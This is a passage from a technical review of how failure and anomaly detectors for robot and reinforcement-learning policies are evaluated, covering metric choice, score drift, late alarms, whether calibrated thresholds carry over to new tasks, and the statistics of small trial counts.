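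*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes other replacements. One gives credit only for an alarm within the first k timesteps of the anomaly. Another gives credit only for the timesteps after the first correct alarm, so a late alarm gets less credit. For users who need just one warning at any time during an anomaly, the paper recommends a composite F-score, which combines recall per anomaly with precision per timestep. The random detector would score 0.80 on the lander by this measure, but this shows no skill because a detector that flagged every timestep would score the same.

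Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacement measures by giving them random scores on six benchmarks. With one random attempt per data series, none of the measures failed badly. The worst was affiliation-F1, which is based on how close in time alarms are to anomalies. Under this measure, a random score reached 90% of the best real detector's result on at most 11% of series. When Lyu kept the best of three random attempts, that share rose to a quarter. Measures based on the ROC curve reached the same share after about ten attempts. Measures based on precision and recall, and the K% rule, hardly changed with more attempts on most benchmarks. A researcher who tries ten versions of a detector and publishes the best AUROC on the same test data may therefore be reporting a result that is mostly due to luck.

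### Scores that drift during the episode

A lander's readings change over a normal flight, and so do most anomaly scores. A rising score inflates AUROC if the faulty timesteps always come after the normal ones, as with the test design of Haider and colleagues. For example, a detector whose score is the timestep number gets a perfect AUROC of 1 when the part of each flight after the fault is compared with the part before it.

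The matched-time comparison removes this advantage. For every faulty flight, Mittag and colleagues also flew a clean one from the same random seed and compared the two flights' scores after timestep 166. The timestep counter has the same scores in both flights, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

*OOD-RL-Bench* applied this comparison to eight detectors and nine faults. Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector to the same 30 clean flights of one policy and tested it on the same 20 flights for each fault. Besides PEDM, the distance from normal and the spread between forecasting networks, they tested an autoencoder, a running sum of deviations, statistics computed over a sliding window, a density estimate and Lyapunov divergence. The density estimate gives high scores to states with few normal states nearby. Lyapunov divergence finds a stretch of normal flight similar to the one being tested and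 measures how quickly the two flights separate afterwards.

Five of the faults alter only the recording. They add noise, set readings to zero, shuffle readings in time, shift all readings abruptly, or delay them by up to ten timesteps. The other four act during the flight. In one, the engine command sticks. In the other three, the craft's movements grow by a constant factor at once, gradually over 200 timesteps, or only when the main engine fires.

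To measure the drift by itself, Mittag and colleagues ran a null test. They labelled every timestep from 166 onward in clean flights as faulty, although no fault had occurred. A score without drift should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test.

| Detector | AUROC in the null test | Matched-time AUROC | Average delay (timesteps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.68 | 0.87 | 272 |
| Sliding-window statistics | 0.64 | 0.84 | 49 |
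| Density estimate | 0.38 | 0.73 | 163 |
| Spread between forecasts | 0.67 | 0.72 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.71 | 130 |
| Distance from normal | 0.66 | 0.65 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.81 | 0.54 | 262 |
| Running sum | 0.64 | 0.50 | 146 |

Some detectors' scores drift over a flight even without a fault, so comparing late timesteps with early ones can misstate how well they detect faults. When Mittag and colleagues made this comparison in faulty flights, Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 0.90 and PEDM 0.94. In a null test on clean flights, Lyapunov divergence still had an AUROC of 0.81, and only the autoencoder's 95% confidence interval included 0.5. In the matched-time comparison, Lyapunov divergence fell to 0.54, barely better than chance, while PEDM fell only to 0.87. The density estimate drifted the other way, so comparing late with early timesteps would understate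 its quality. The problem extends beyond this benchmark, since 8 of 15 detectors in the group's later study separated clean data by time alone.

The matched-time results also varied greatly by fault. For each of the first four recording faults, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997. The best AUROC was 0.70 for delayed readings, probably because every delayed reading is itself normal, and 0.64 for the fault that acts only when the main engine fires. A benchmark with only the easy faults would have made several of these detectors look almost perfect.

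Mittag and colleagues subtract the drift by computing an adjusted AUROC, which is the original value minus the null value plus 0.5, but they use it only as a diagnostic. AUROCs are not additive, so this adjustment would give PEDM about 0.76, well below its matched-time result.

Drift can still hide a real response in the matched-time comparison. The comparison pools all the timesteps after 166, so it also compares a faulty flight's score at timestep 200 with a clean flight's score at timestep 450. If scores rose by 1 at every timestep and the fault added 10, the faulty flight would score higher than the clean one at every timestep, but the pooled AUROC would be only about 0.53.

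A fault that acts during the flight also changes where the craft goes, so at the same timestep the faulty craft may be tumbling while the craft in the matching run without the fault is sitting on the pad. The density estimate did best on the sticking engine, with an AUROC of 0.92. Mittag and colleagues attribute this to the craft ending up in unusual places and warn against concluding that the detector identifies engine faults.

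Comparing late timesteps with early ones is practical because it needs only one recording, and nobody can repeat an episode exactly on a real robot, with and without the fault. But the null test is practical too, since it needs only clean episodes, which researchers usually have. If its AUROC is clearly different from 0.5, a comparison of late with early timesteps isn't good evidence that the detector works. A good matched-time result doesn't show that the detector will raise an alarm in service, where there is no matching clean episode to compare against and the threshold has to allow for the drift.

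### Late alarms

A detector that raises its alarm after the robot has dropped the mug has detected the failure too late to prevent it. The simplest measure of lateness is detection delay, the number of timesteps from the start of the fault to the next alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 timesteps, the longest possible.

Frequent false alarms shorten the delay. A detector that flags 5% of timesteps at random would have an average delay of about 19 timesteps, shorter than that of any detector in the table. Similarly, the running sum had the shortest delay, 146 timesteps, on the fault that acts only when the main engine fires, although its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. PEDM ranked the timesteps best on that fault but never raised an alarm.

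Römer and colleagues (2026) average the alarm time over correctly flagged failures only, which favors a detector that flags very little. On the simulated pushing task, the copied-network score had an average alarm time of zero, the best possible, but it flagged 15% of failures and 14% of successes. To avoid this problem, they rank alarm times only among detectors that flag at least 40% of failures and leave at least 40% of successes unflagged.

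Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes at or before the failure time. The failure time is the earliest moment when the mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, when a human operator would take over. A language model labelled these times from video for about one cent per failed episode. Podolinsky and colleagues plot this early TPR against the FPR per episode and report its average over FPRs from zero to 40%.

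A detector that raises an alarm at the first timestep of every episode has an early TPR of 100%, so the measure is meaningless without the FPR. The results also need a baseline, such as a detector that flags random episodes at the first timestep. It would score 20%, because its early TPR would equal its FPR, which averages 20% over that range. On unseen tasks with a real robot, the best two detectors scored 25.8% and 25.1%.

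The result also depends on when the labeller marks the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues rescored the detectors with every failure time moved one second later, and again with two. All the detectors' scores improved, most of all for those that tended to raise late alarms. Their own detector kept its rank in simulation, but on the real robot, where it had led by less than one point, a one-second shift put a *SAFE* detector ahead. One second is a large change there because more than half the real-robot failures were failed grasps, which happened 4.7 seconds into the episode on average. With a lead this small, we can't tell which detector is better until several people label the same videos and the ranking stays the same despite their disagreements.

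Time-weighted accuracy combines lateness and false alarms in one number. Each detected failure earns 1 minus its alarm time, as a fraction of the longest episode, and each missed failure earns zero. The measure is

½ × (average credit per failure + 1 − FPR).

A detector that always raises an alarm immediately scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm. But the formula trades earlier alarms against false alarms at a fixed rate. Raising the alarm at the start of every failed episode instead of halfway through improves the result as much as cutting the FPR by 50 percentage points. In the real-robot test with new background objects, the noise score had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.64, the copied-network score 0.61 and the disagreement score 0.58. The top two had flagged more than half of the successful attempts, and few operators would accept that many needless stops in exchange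 for earlier alarms. Without the credit for early alarms, the order reverses, with 0.73 for the disagreement score against 0.70 and 0.69 for the other two.

Early TPR suits a detector that has to prevent damage, particularly if researchers subtract the time the robot needs to stop. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm at the moment of failure as early, but that is too late to prevent damage. Delay suits lasting faults, such as a worn joint, where every minute of undetected operation adds to the damage. Ordinary TPR is enough if a warehouse uses the alarm only to send someone to pick up a dropped box.

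The most direct evidence comes from connecting the alarm to its response and counting the failures this prevents. Gupta and colleagues did this with the taxiing aircraft. In one test case, the share of starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway fell from 25.8% to 18.2%, a reduction of only about 29%, although the detector flagged over 90% of unsafe images at that airport. The braking was probably too gentle. Each flagged image slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second, so at 25 images a second it would lose at most 2 of its 5 metres per second in 8 seconds. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the detector slowed an aircraft that was in no danger.

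## Whether a threshold holds for new tasks and retrained controllers

People will ask a robot that follows written instructions to do tasks its engineers never tried during calibration. Researchers disagree about whether the old threshold still works on those tasks. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, conclude that thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks "transfer well in practice". Podolinsky and colleagues found that on unfamiliar tasks, conformal thresholds usually produced a higher false positive rate than the target, often nearly double. Neither group claims that the mathematical guarantee strictly covers new tasks, but they disagree about how large the error is.

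### What breaks exchangeability

The guarantee requires the new episode's score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose an engineer calibrates on 99 successful attempts at closing a drawer, and the robot then closes the same drawer again. Nothing distinguishes the hundredth attempt from the others, so its highest score has a 1% chance of exceeding all of theirs. If the next job is to fit a plug into a socket, the robot may hesitate and correct itself even when it succeeds. Its score will then probably rank near the top, and the guarantee no longer applies.

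A modest shift in the scores can change the FPR substantially. If the highest scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold has an FPR of 5%, a new task that raises every score by half a standard deviation raises the FPR to 13%, and one that raises them by a full standard deviation raises it to 26%. Lowering every score by one standard deviation cuts the FPR to 0.4%, but if the scores of failed episodes fall too, the detector will miss more of them.

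A changed environment can have the same effect on a familiar task. In the test with new background objects, Römer and colleagues had calibrated each task separately at a nominal 10%. The two unfamiliarity scores still interrupted more than half of the successful attempts, while the disagreement score stayed close to the target, so the effect depends heavily on the score. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also names worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior as causes.

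Sometimes a detector's ranking of timesteps fails along with its threshold, and choosing a new threshold can't fix the ranking. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of a robot policy's camera image with a black rectangle and trained a probe on the policy's activations. In failed episodes, the probe separated the timesteps just before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. That figure is inflated because the training and test episodes started from the same positions. When they displaced the image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

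Retraining a policy changes the internal activations that a probe reads. *SAFE* needed separate detectors for two versions of one policy, trained for different robots, because their activations differed. Retraining from a new seed would probably also require a new detector, since nothing makes a given unit carry the same information in both networks. A detector that reads only positions and velocities avoids this problem, but its inputs still change because the retrained policy moves differently.

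Interventions after alarms can make recalibrated thresholds too low, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose operators stop every episode that sets off an alarm, and engineers recalibrate each month on the episodes that ended in success. The new data then exclude the highest-scoring episodes that would have succeeded. With a 5% target and plenty of episodes, the second threshold sits at the 95th percentile of the lowest 95% of scores, so its true FPR is 9.75%. The tenth threshold has an FPR of 40%. Engineers can avoid this by letting a random sample of flagged episodes continue where that is safe.

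A similar problem arises when a robot uses the score to choose its actions. The system in *SentryVLA* (2026) samples candidate actions and uses a calibrated score to select among them. Its conformal guarantee applies to a single sampled candidate and does not extend to the one selected by its score.

### Evidence that thresholds carry over

Park and colleagues trained a detector on a policy's activations so that the highest score in a failed episode would exceed the highest score in a successful one. They set a functional band from successful episodes on seen tasks, then applied it to tasks they had not used to train the detector or set the band. In both groups of tasks, the average score of successful episodes stayed low throughout, while that of failed episodes climbed. They base their claim about transfer largely on this pattern holding in both groups.

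An average profile is weak evidence about false alarms, which come from the few successes with the highest peaks. A new task could leave the average almost unchanged while one success in five briefly crossed the band. Their accuracy figures say more. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, and since the TPR can't exceed 1,

FPR ≤ 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy).

The table applies this ceiling to their results, which are averages over target FPRs of 15%, 20% and 25%. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, and LIBERO and VLABench are simulated benchmarks.

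| Policy and tasks | Balanced accuracy, seen tasks | Balanced accuracy, unseen tasks | Highest possible FPR, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.852 | 0.834 | 33% |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.885 | 0.892 | 22% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.856 | 0.713 | 57% |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.966 | 0.914 | 17% |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.968 | 0.972 | 6% |

On the real robot, both ceilings are below the average target of 20%, so the thresholds carried over, at least on average. For π0 in simulation, the ceiling is only slightly above the target. The large drop on VLABench could come from false alarms, misses or both.

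A wide gap between the scores of successes and failures may explain the favourable cases better than good calibration does, because an imprecise threshold can still separate scores that are far apart. With OpenVLA, an uncalibrated fixed threshold of 0.5 gave a balanced accuracy of 0.792 on unseen tasks, not far below the band's 0.834. With π0, the fixed threshold did much worse than the band, at 0.707 against 0.892.

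On unseen tasks, *SAFE* stayed close to its target FPR on only two of five benchmarks. One of the three exceptions was π0 on LIBERO, where the simpler *SAFE* probe ranked episodes about as well on unseen tasks (AUROC 0.733) as on seen ones (0.735), but the threshold did not keep the FPR close to its target on unseen tasks.

### The VLA-TuG study

Podolinsky and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of targets with measured rates. Their probe, VLA-TuG, reads the activations of GR00T-N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. They ran the model on 218 simulated tasks and recorded 2,180 episodes, of which 1,258 failed.

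They held out tasks in three ways. In the mildest, they withheld 43 individual tasks, although similar ones could remain in the training data. In the second, they withheld 56 tasks whose combination of skill, object and goal appeared nowhere in training. In the hardest, they withheld an entire skill, such as pushing buttons, which removed 9 to 59 tasks. They ran each of the first two designs with three random seeds and the third once for each of eight skills, making 14 runs in total. In every run, they split the episodes from the remaining tasks into 65% for training the probe, 15% for choosing among its saved versions, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for testing on seen tasks.

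They then set thresholds for seven target FPRs from 10% to 50%, using the conformal threshold on each episode's highest score, the functional band, and Learn-then-Test with a 10% risk of error. Learn-then-Test also had to guarantee a minimum early TPR, the share of failures caught in time. For each target FPR, they reported the highest minimum that Learn-then-Test could accept in at least half the runs.

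The table gives the average measured FPR, with the number of runs that met the target in brackets.

| Target FPR | Conformal, seen tasks | Conformal, unseen tasks | Learn-then-Test, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% (8 of 14) | 15.6% (7 of 14) | no threshold accepted |
| 15% | 14.2% (8 of 14) | 25.8% (2 of 14) | 9.8% (6 of 7) |
| 20% | 19.2% (8 of 14) | 37.2% (3 of 14) | 15.5% (5 of 7) |
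| 25% | 25.1% (8 of 14) | 48.7% (1 of 14) | 22.7% (6 of 8) |
| 30% | 28.6% (8 of 14) | 56.9% (0 of 14) | 24.5% (6 of 7) |
| 40% | 37.6% (9 of 14) | 69.8% (0 of 14) | 43.3% (6 of 10) |
| 50% | 46.1% (10 of 14) | 79.2% (0 of 14) | 59.2% (4 of 10) |

On seen tasks, the conformal threshold met its target in 57–71% of runs, while Learn-then-Test met its target in every run it accepted. On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test met the FPR target in 40–86% of accepted runs and the early TPR target in 57–90%. At each target above 10%, it did not accept 4 to 7 runs.

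According to the abstract, the other methods met their FPR target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of runs. For the conformal threshold, this is true only at targets of 15% and above, since it met the 10% target in half the runs. The functional band is also an exception, since it met the 15% target in 29% of runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids such bands because new conditions can change how fast a robot works. Here the band wasn't clearly worse than the constant threshold. At a 20% target, its average FPR on unseen tasks was 30.7%, compared with 37.2% for the constant threshold, but it also caught fewer failures in time.

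### Is the comparison fair?

A conformal threshold bounds the average FPR over many calibrations, so the FPR in a single run can exceed the target even when the guarantee holds. Suppose there are 80 successful episodes for calibration and 80 for testing, roughly the numbers in this study, and the target is 20%. The threshold is then the 16th highest calibration score. The measured FPR meets the target if at most 16 test episodes score higher, which happens when the top 32 of all 160 scores include at least 16 from the calibration set. If the episodes are exchangeable, the probability of this is about 58%, close to the 57% that Podolinsky and colleagues observed.

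The seen-task results are therefore not evidence against conformal thresholds. The average false positive rate was also at or below the target in six of seven cases, and 0.1 percentage points above it in the seventh.

On unseen tasks, the average false alarm rates are far above their targets, and variation between single runs can't explain this. With a 20% target, the probe raised false alarms on 37% of successful episodes. This is strong evidence that thresholds for this probe and this policy don't carry over to unseen tasks.

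It is much weaker evidence that Learn-then-Test works better on new tasks. The method requires a margin because it accepts a threshold only with high confidence that this particular threshold meets the target. In the version used here, each threshold had to pass at a significance level of 0.0025. With 80 successful calibration episodes and a 20% target, at most 6 may set off an alarm, whereas the conformal rule allows 15. With a 10% target, only one may, which helps explain why the method accepted no threshold at that target.

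Since both methods put a constant threshold on the same score, a fairer comparison matches them by their FPR on seen tasks.

| Method and target | FPR, seen tasks | FPR, unseen tasks | Early TPR, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Conformal, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
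| Learn-then-Test, 50% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 77.6% |
| Conformal, 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 77.3% |

The two methods are almost indistinguishable when matched in this way. Learn-then-Test seems to have met its guarantees more often because its thresholds were higher, and an engineer could get much the same detector by halving the conformal target.

The match isn't perfect, because the Learn-then-Test rows cover only accepted runs. Those are presumably the runs in which the probe separated successes from failures best, so leaving out the others makes the method look better than it is. Refusing is still useful because it lets the engineer know before deployment that the probe can't deliver the requested rates, whereas the conformal rule would have returned a threshold with no warning.

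The shares are also imprecise. When a share is based on only seven runs, one run changes it by 14 percentage points. The smallest unseen set has nine tasks, or about 90 episodes, of which perhaps 40 succeeded. In each of the first two designs, the three seeds use the same unseen episodes, so the 14 runs contain only ten different unseen sets. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the shares as trends rather than precise rates. They retrained the probe but never the policy, so their runs provide no evidence about retrained controllers.

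### Recalibration and the data it needs

The most direct remedy is to set a new threshold for each task. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does this with 19 successful episodes per task, the minimum for a 5% target. If a policy succeeds in 30% of attempts at a new task, collecting 19 successes takes about 63 attempts, during which the robot has no reliable alarm. A retrained policy needs new episodes for every task it performs. Computing time is not an obstacle, as Podolinsky and colleagues retrained their probe in 7 seconds and recalibrated it in under 2 milliseconds.

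Recalibrating the threshold for new tasks restores the FPR but not the detection rate. At an FPR of about 15%, VLA-TuG caught 65% of failures in time on seen tasks and 35% on unseen ones.

Engineers who can't collect data on every new task could calibrate on tasks that the probe didn't train on. In the VLA-TuG study, the calibration episodes were new, but they came from tasks the probe had trained on, while the test tasks were new to it. If engineers drew the training, calibration and future tasks at random from one pool, the calibration and future tasks would be exchangeable, and the sample size would be the number of tasks instead of episodes. With one successful episode from each task, a 5% target needs 19 calibration tasks, more than the ten in the LIBERO suite that many of these studies use. This method would not protect against a new skill from outside the pool.

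*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to anticipate changes in test conditions by running the policy again with distracting objects in view or reworded instructions, then adding these episodes to the calibration data of a *SAFE* probe. The test included new objects, new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions. On a real robot running π0, the extra calibration data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, and adding such episodes to the probe's training data as well raised it to 0.54. Flagging every episode would have scored 0.73. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the full method reached 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every episode.

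Rajaprakash and colleagues also report higher areas under the ROC curve in all their settings. These areas aren't comparable with ordinary AUROCs, because they traced the curve from nine calibrated thresholds and used a scale on which flagging every episode scores zero instead of the usual 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the FPR came closer to its target.

Weighted conformal methods keep the old episodes but count some more than others. Suppose the calibration set has 80 drawer closings and 20 cup stackings, and at a new site the two jobs are equally common. Each drawer episode then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each cup episode 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The threshold comes from the weighted ranks. It is less precise than an unweighted threshold, because the 100 weighted episodes carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The engineer also has to know or estimate how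 much more or less common each kind of episode has become, which is easy for two named jobs but hard for camera images. A task absent from the calibration data has no episodes to reweight.

Online methods adjust the threshold during service. After each successful episode, the system raises the threshold by s(1 − a) if there was a false alarm and lowers it by s × a if there wasn't, where a is the target FPR and s is a step size. After T successes with F false alarms, the threshold has moved by s(F − aT) in total, so

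F/T − a = (total movement of the threshold) / (sT).

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't end up much more than 1 away from where it started, because it stops rising once it is above every score and stops falling once it is below them all. The measured FPR therefore approaches the target as the number of successes, T, grows, even if the episodes aren't exchangeable. With a step size of 0.05, the measured FPR differs from the target by at most about 10 percentage points after 200 successes and 2 points after 1,000.

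That protection is slow to take effect for a robot starting a new task. The method also requires knowing which flagged episodes would have succeeded, which no one can observe if the alarm stops the robot. If a joint wears out gradually, the threshold may rise along with the scores, so the alarm never sounds. Podolinsky and colleagues leave online adaptation of their probe to future work.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

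The favourable and unfavourable results come from different detectors, policies and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. A decisive experiment would run several detectors, including those of Park and colleagues and Podolinsky and colleagues, on the same episodes. Researchers would draw at least a hundred tasks at random from a large pool and split them into one group for training the detectors, one for calibration only and one for the final test. They would add a fourth group of tasks that require new skills.

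The researchers would also train the policy several times from different seeds. For each new policy, they would refit the detector and compare the old threshold with one recalibrated on that policy. They would run every flagged episode to its end in simulation to learn which alarms were false. They would compare calibration methods at equal FPRs on seen tasks. They would count a refused run as a detector that never raises an alarm, with an FPR and TPR of zero.

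If the average FPR on new tasks stayed near the target for most detectors, Park and colleagues would be right in general. If it stayed near the target only for detectors with a wide gap between successes and failures, engineers would have to check that gap before trusting an old threshold. If it rose even after calibration on tasks outside the detector's training, engineers would have to recalibrate for every task. The researchers should report the FPR for each task as well as the average, because a detector that interrupts no successful attempts at half the tasks and 40% of them at the other half still averages 20%.

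## How much a few trials can show

In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Experiments of this size are normal in robotics. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reviewed 13 papers on learned robot policies and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and never gave confidence intervals. Of the 113 papers on robot hands in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), only 70 state how many real trials their main result is based on. The calculations below treat trials as independent, which isn't quite true of episodes that share a policy.

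### Confidence intervals for a rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range of rates consistent with the observed count, computed by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of experiments. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is computed from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%.

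If a detector catches all n failures, the upper limit is 100%, and the lower limit L solves Lⁿ = 0.025, so

L = 0.025^(1/n).

If n normal episodes set off no alarms, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The 26% bound given earlier for Sentinel's miss rate put the whole 5% risk on one side. The two-sided interval extends to 31%.

The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation instead. It contains every rate p that lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of the observed share p̂, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives the two limits:

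(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The lower limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to n/(n + z²) when the event occurs in all n trials, and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²) when it occurs in none. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials, and the table includes some of these.

| Result | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
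|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% | 57–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–28% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 2–40% |
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% | 40–89% |
| 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% | 60–98% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 72–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% | 84–100% |

A detector that catches five out of five failures may still miss about half of all failures. For Sentinel, the exact confidence intervals are 69% to 100% for the TPR and 0.3% to 45% for the FPR. If 2% of a fleet's episodes fail, the share of alarms that are real would range from 3% with the worst combination of these limits to 89% with the best.

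The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unsuitable for small samples. For ten out of ten it has a width of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook interval on simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. For ten out of ten, both intervals start at 72%.

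Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval needlessly wide, and according to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), it can require more robot trials than necessary. *CORE-RL* (2026) still uses it to bound how often a learned policy fails, because its coverage is guaranteed at any sample size. The guarantee matters most for very good detectors. If the true detection rate is 98.5%, ten trials include at least one miss 14% of the time. The Wilson interval for nine detections out of ten has an upper limit of 98.2%, and more misses lower that limit, so the interval excludes the true rate in all of those experiments. The exact interval is therefore the safer choice for a claim about safety, while the Wilson interval is fine for most research comparisons.

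An interval narrows slowly as trials are added, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives a margin of about 30 percentage points with ten episodes and 10 points with 100, for a success rate near 50%. Arkhangelskiy calculates that a margin of 5 points requires about 380 trials.

### The rule of three

When an event never occurs in n trials, 3/n is a quick upper limit on its rate. It comes from the one-sided 95% bound used earlier, (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

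n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. With ten trials, this approximation gives 30%, while the full formula gives 26%. With 100 trials, the two agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. For a two-sided interval, the 3 becomes 3.7.

To show that an FPR is below 0.1%, an engineer therefore needs 3,000 clean episodes without a false alarm. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. The rule also works for machines that run continuously. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, 300 hours without one implies a rate of at most one per 100 hours.

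### Comparing two detectors

Suppose detector A catches nine of ten failures and detector B catches seven of another ten, so that together they miss four of 20. If those four misses had fallen at random among the 20 failures, the chance of a split at least as uneven as one and three would be 58%. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, so the result is almost no evidence that A is better. With ten failures each, even a detector that catches all ten differs significantly, at the usual 5% level, only from one that catches five or fewer.

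If all rates were equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian calculation gives a 16% probability that B is really the better detector. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) uses this method to compare two policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts. It finds an 11% probability that the second is better, while Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.26. Probabilities like these may be enough for choosing which detector to develop further, but they are weak support for a published claim.

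Comparing two results by checking whether their intervals overlap can mislead, as the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) warns in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. If detector A catches 45 of 50 failures and detector B catches 36 of 50, their Wilson intervals (79–96% and 58–83%) overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.04.

The power of an experiment is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there is one. If the true detection rates are 90% and 70%, an experiment with ten failures per detector has a power of about 6%. In 19% of such experiments, the worse detector catches at least as many failures as the better one. For a power of 80%, the number of failures needed per detector is approximately

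n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For 90% and 70%, this is 7.85 × 0.30/0.04, or 59 failures for each detector. Fisher's test is somewhat cautious and needs about 70.

Halving the difference between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a real robot try to put a carrot on a plate 100 times with each of two policies. The success rates were 68% and 76%, and none of their tests could distinguish the two policies. They estimate that if those were the true rates, a reliable answer would take about 500 trials per policy, which is also what the formula gives.

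### Testing both detectors on the same episodes

Unlike two policies, two detectors can be compared on the same recorded episodes, as long as neither detector's alarm changes what the robot does. The comparison then depends only on the failures that one detector catches and the other misses. McNemar's test uses the fact that, if the detectors are equally good, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favor either one. Six disagreements that all favor detector A give a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.03, while five give 0.06. If A catches nine of ten failures and detector B catches seven of the same ten, the p-value is at least 0.5, which is its value when B catches no failure that A misses.

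With more failures, the saving is large. If g is the gap between the true rates and d is the share of failures on which the detectors disagree, the number needed for 80% power is approximately

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g².

If detector A catches 90% of failures, B catches 70%, and their misses are independent, then d is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%, and n is 65. Testing the detectors on separate failures would require 59 each, or 118 in total. If A catches every failure that B catches, d falls to 20% and n to about 37. Similar detectors often miss the same difficult failures, so n is probably usually between 37 and 65. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a 5-point gap requires 600 to 1,500 pairs, which by this formula implies that the detectors disagree on roughly 20% to 50% of trials.

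If an alarm stops the robot, the two detectors can't share episodes, and the best substitute is to match the starting conditions of their separate episodes. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) does this for policies. Its operators set up one starting condition, run every policy from it in random order without knowing which is which, and then move to the next. Random order also spreads changes in lighting or wear evenly across the policies. Such details of the setup can affect results more than the difference under study. Arkhangelskiy found that one policy's completion rate changed by 22 points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side.

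### The best of many tries

Suppose a researcher tests ten detectors that each catch 70% of failures, with ten failures per detector, and reports the best result. If the detectors' misses are unrelated, the best one catches nine of its ten failures on average. There is a 25% chance that at least one detector catches all ten.

| Detectors tried | Average best result with 10 failures | Chance of a perfect result with 10 failures | Average best result with 100 failures |
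|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% | 70% |
| 5 | 86% | 13% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 25% | 77% |
| 20 | 94% | 44% | 78% |

The inflation is smaller if the detectors are tested on the same failures and tend to miss the same ones. It also occurs when the ten tries are different settings of one detector, such as averaging windows or thresholds.

Chance can also make a detector seem better at some fault types than others. If a detector catches 70% of each of ten fault types, and the researcher tests ten episodes of each, it will on average appear to catch about 90% of its best type and 47% of its worst. A reader might then try to explain why it seems good at stuck motors and bad at drifting sensors. Significance tests don't prevent this by themselves. If two detectors are equally good on 20 fault types, and each of the 20 independent tests has a 5% risk of a false finding, the chance of at least one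 false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A Bonferroni correction would test each fault type at the 0.25% level. The LBM Team applies this correction across all pairs of policies compared on a task, so ten policies would mean 45 comparisons at about 0.1% each. The team does not correct for the number of tasks, because that would make the individual tests too strict.

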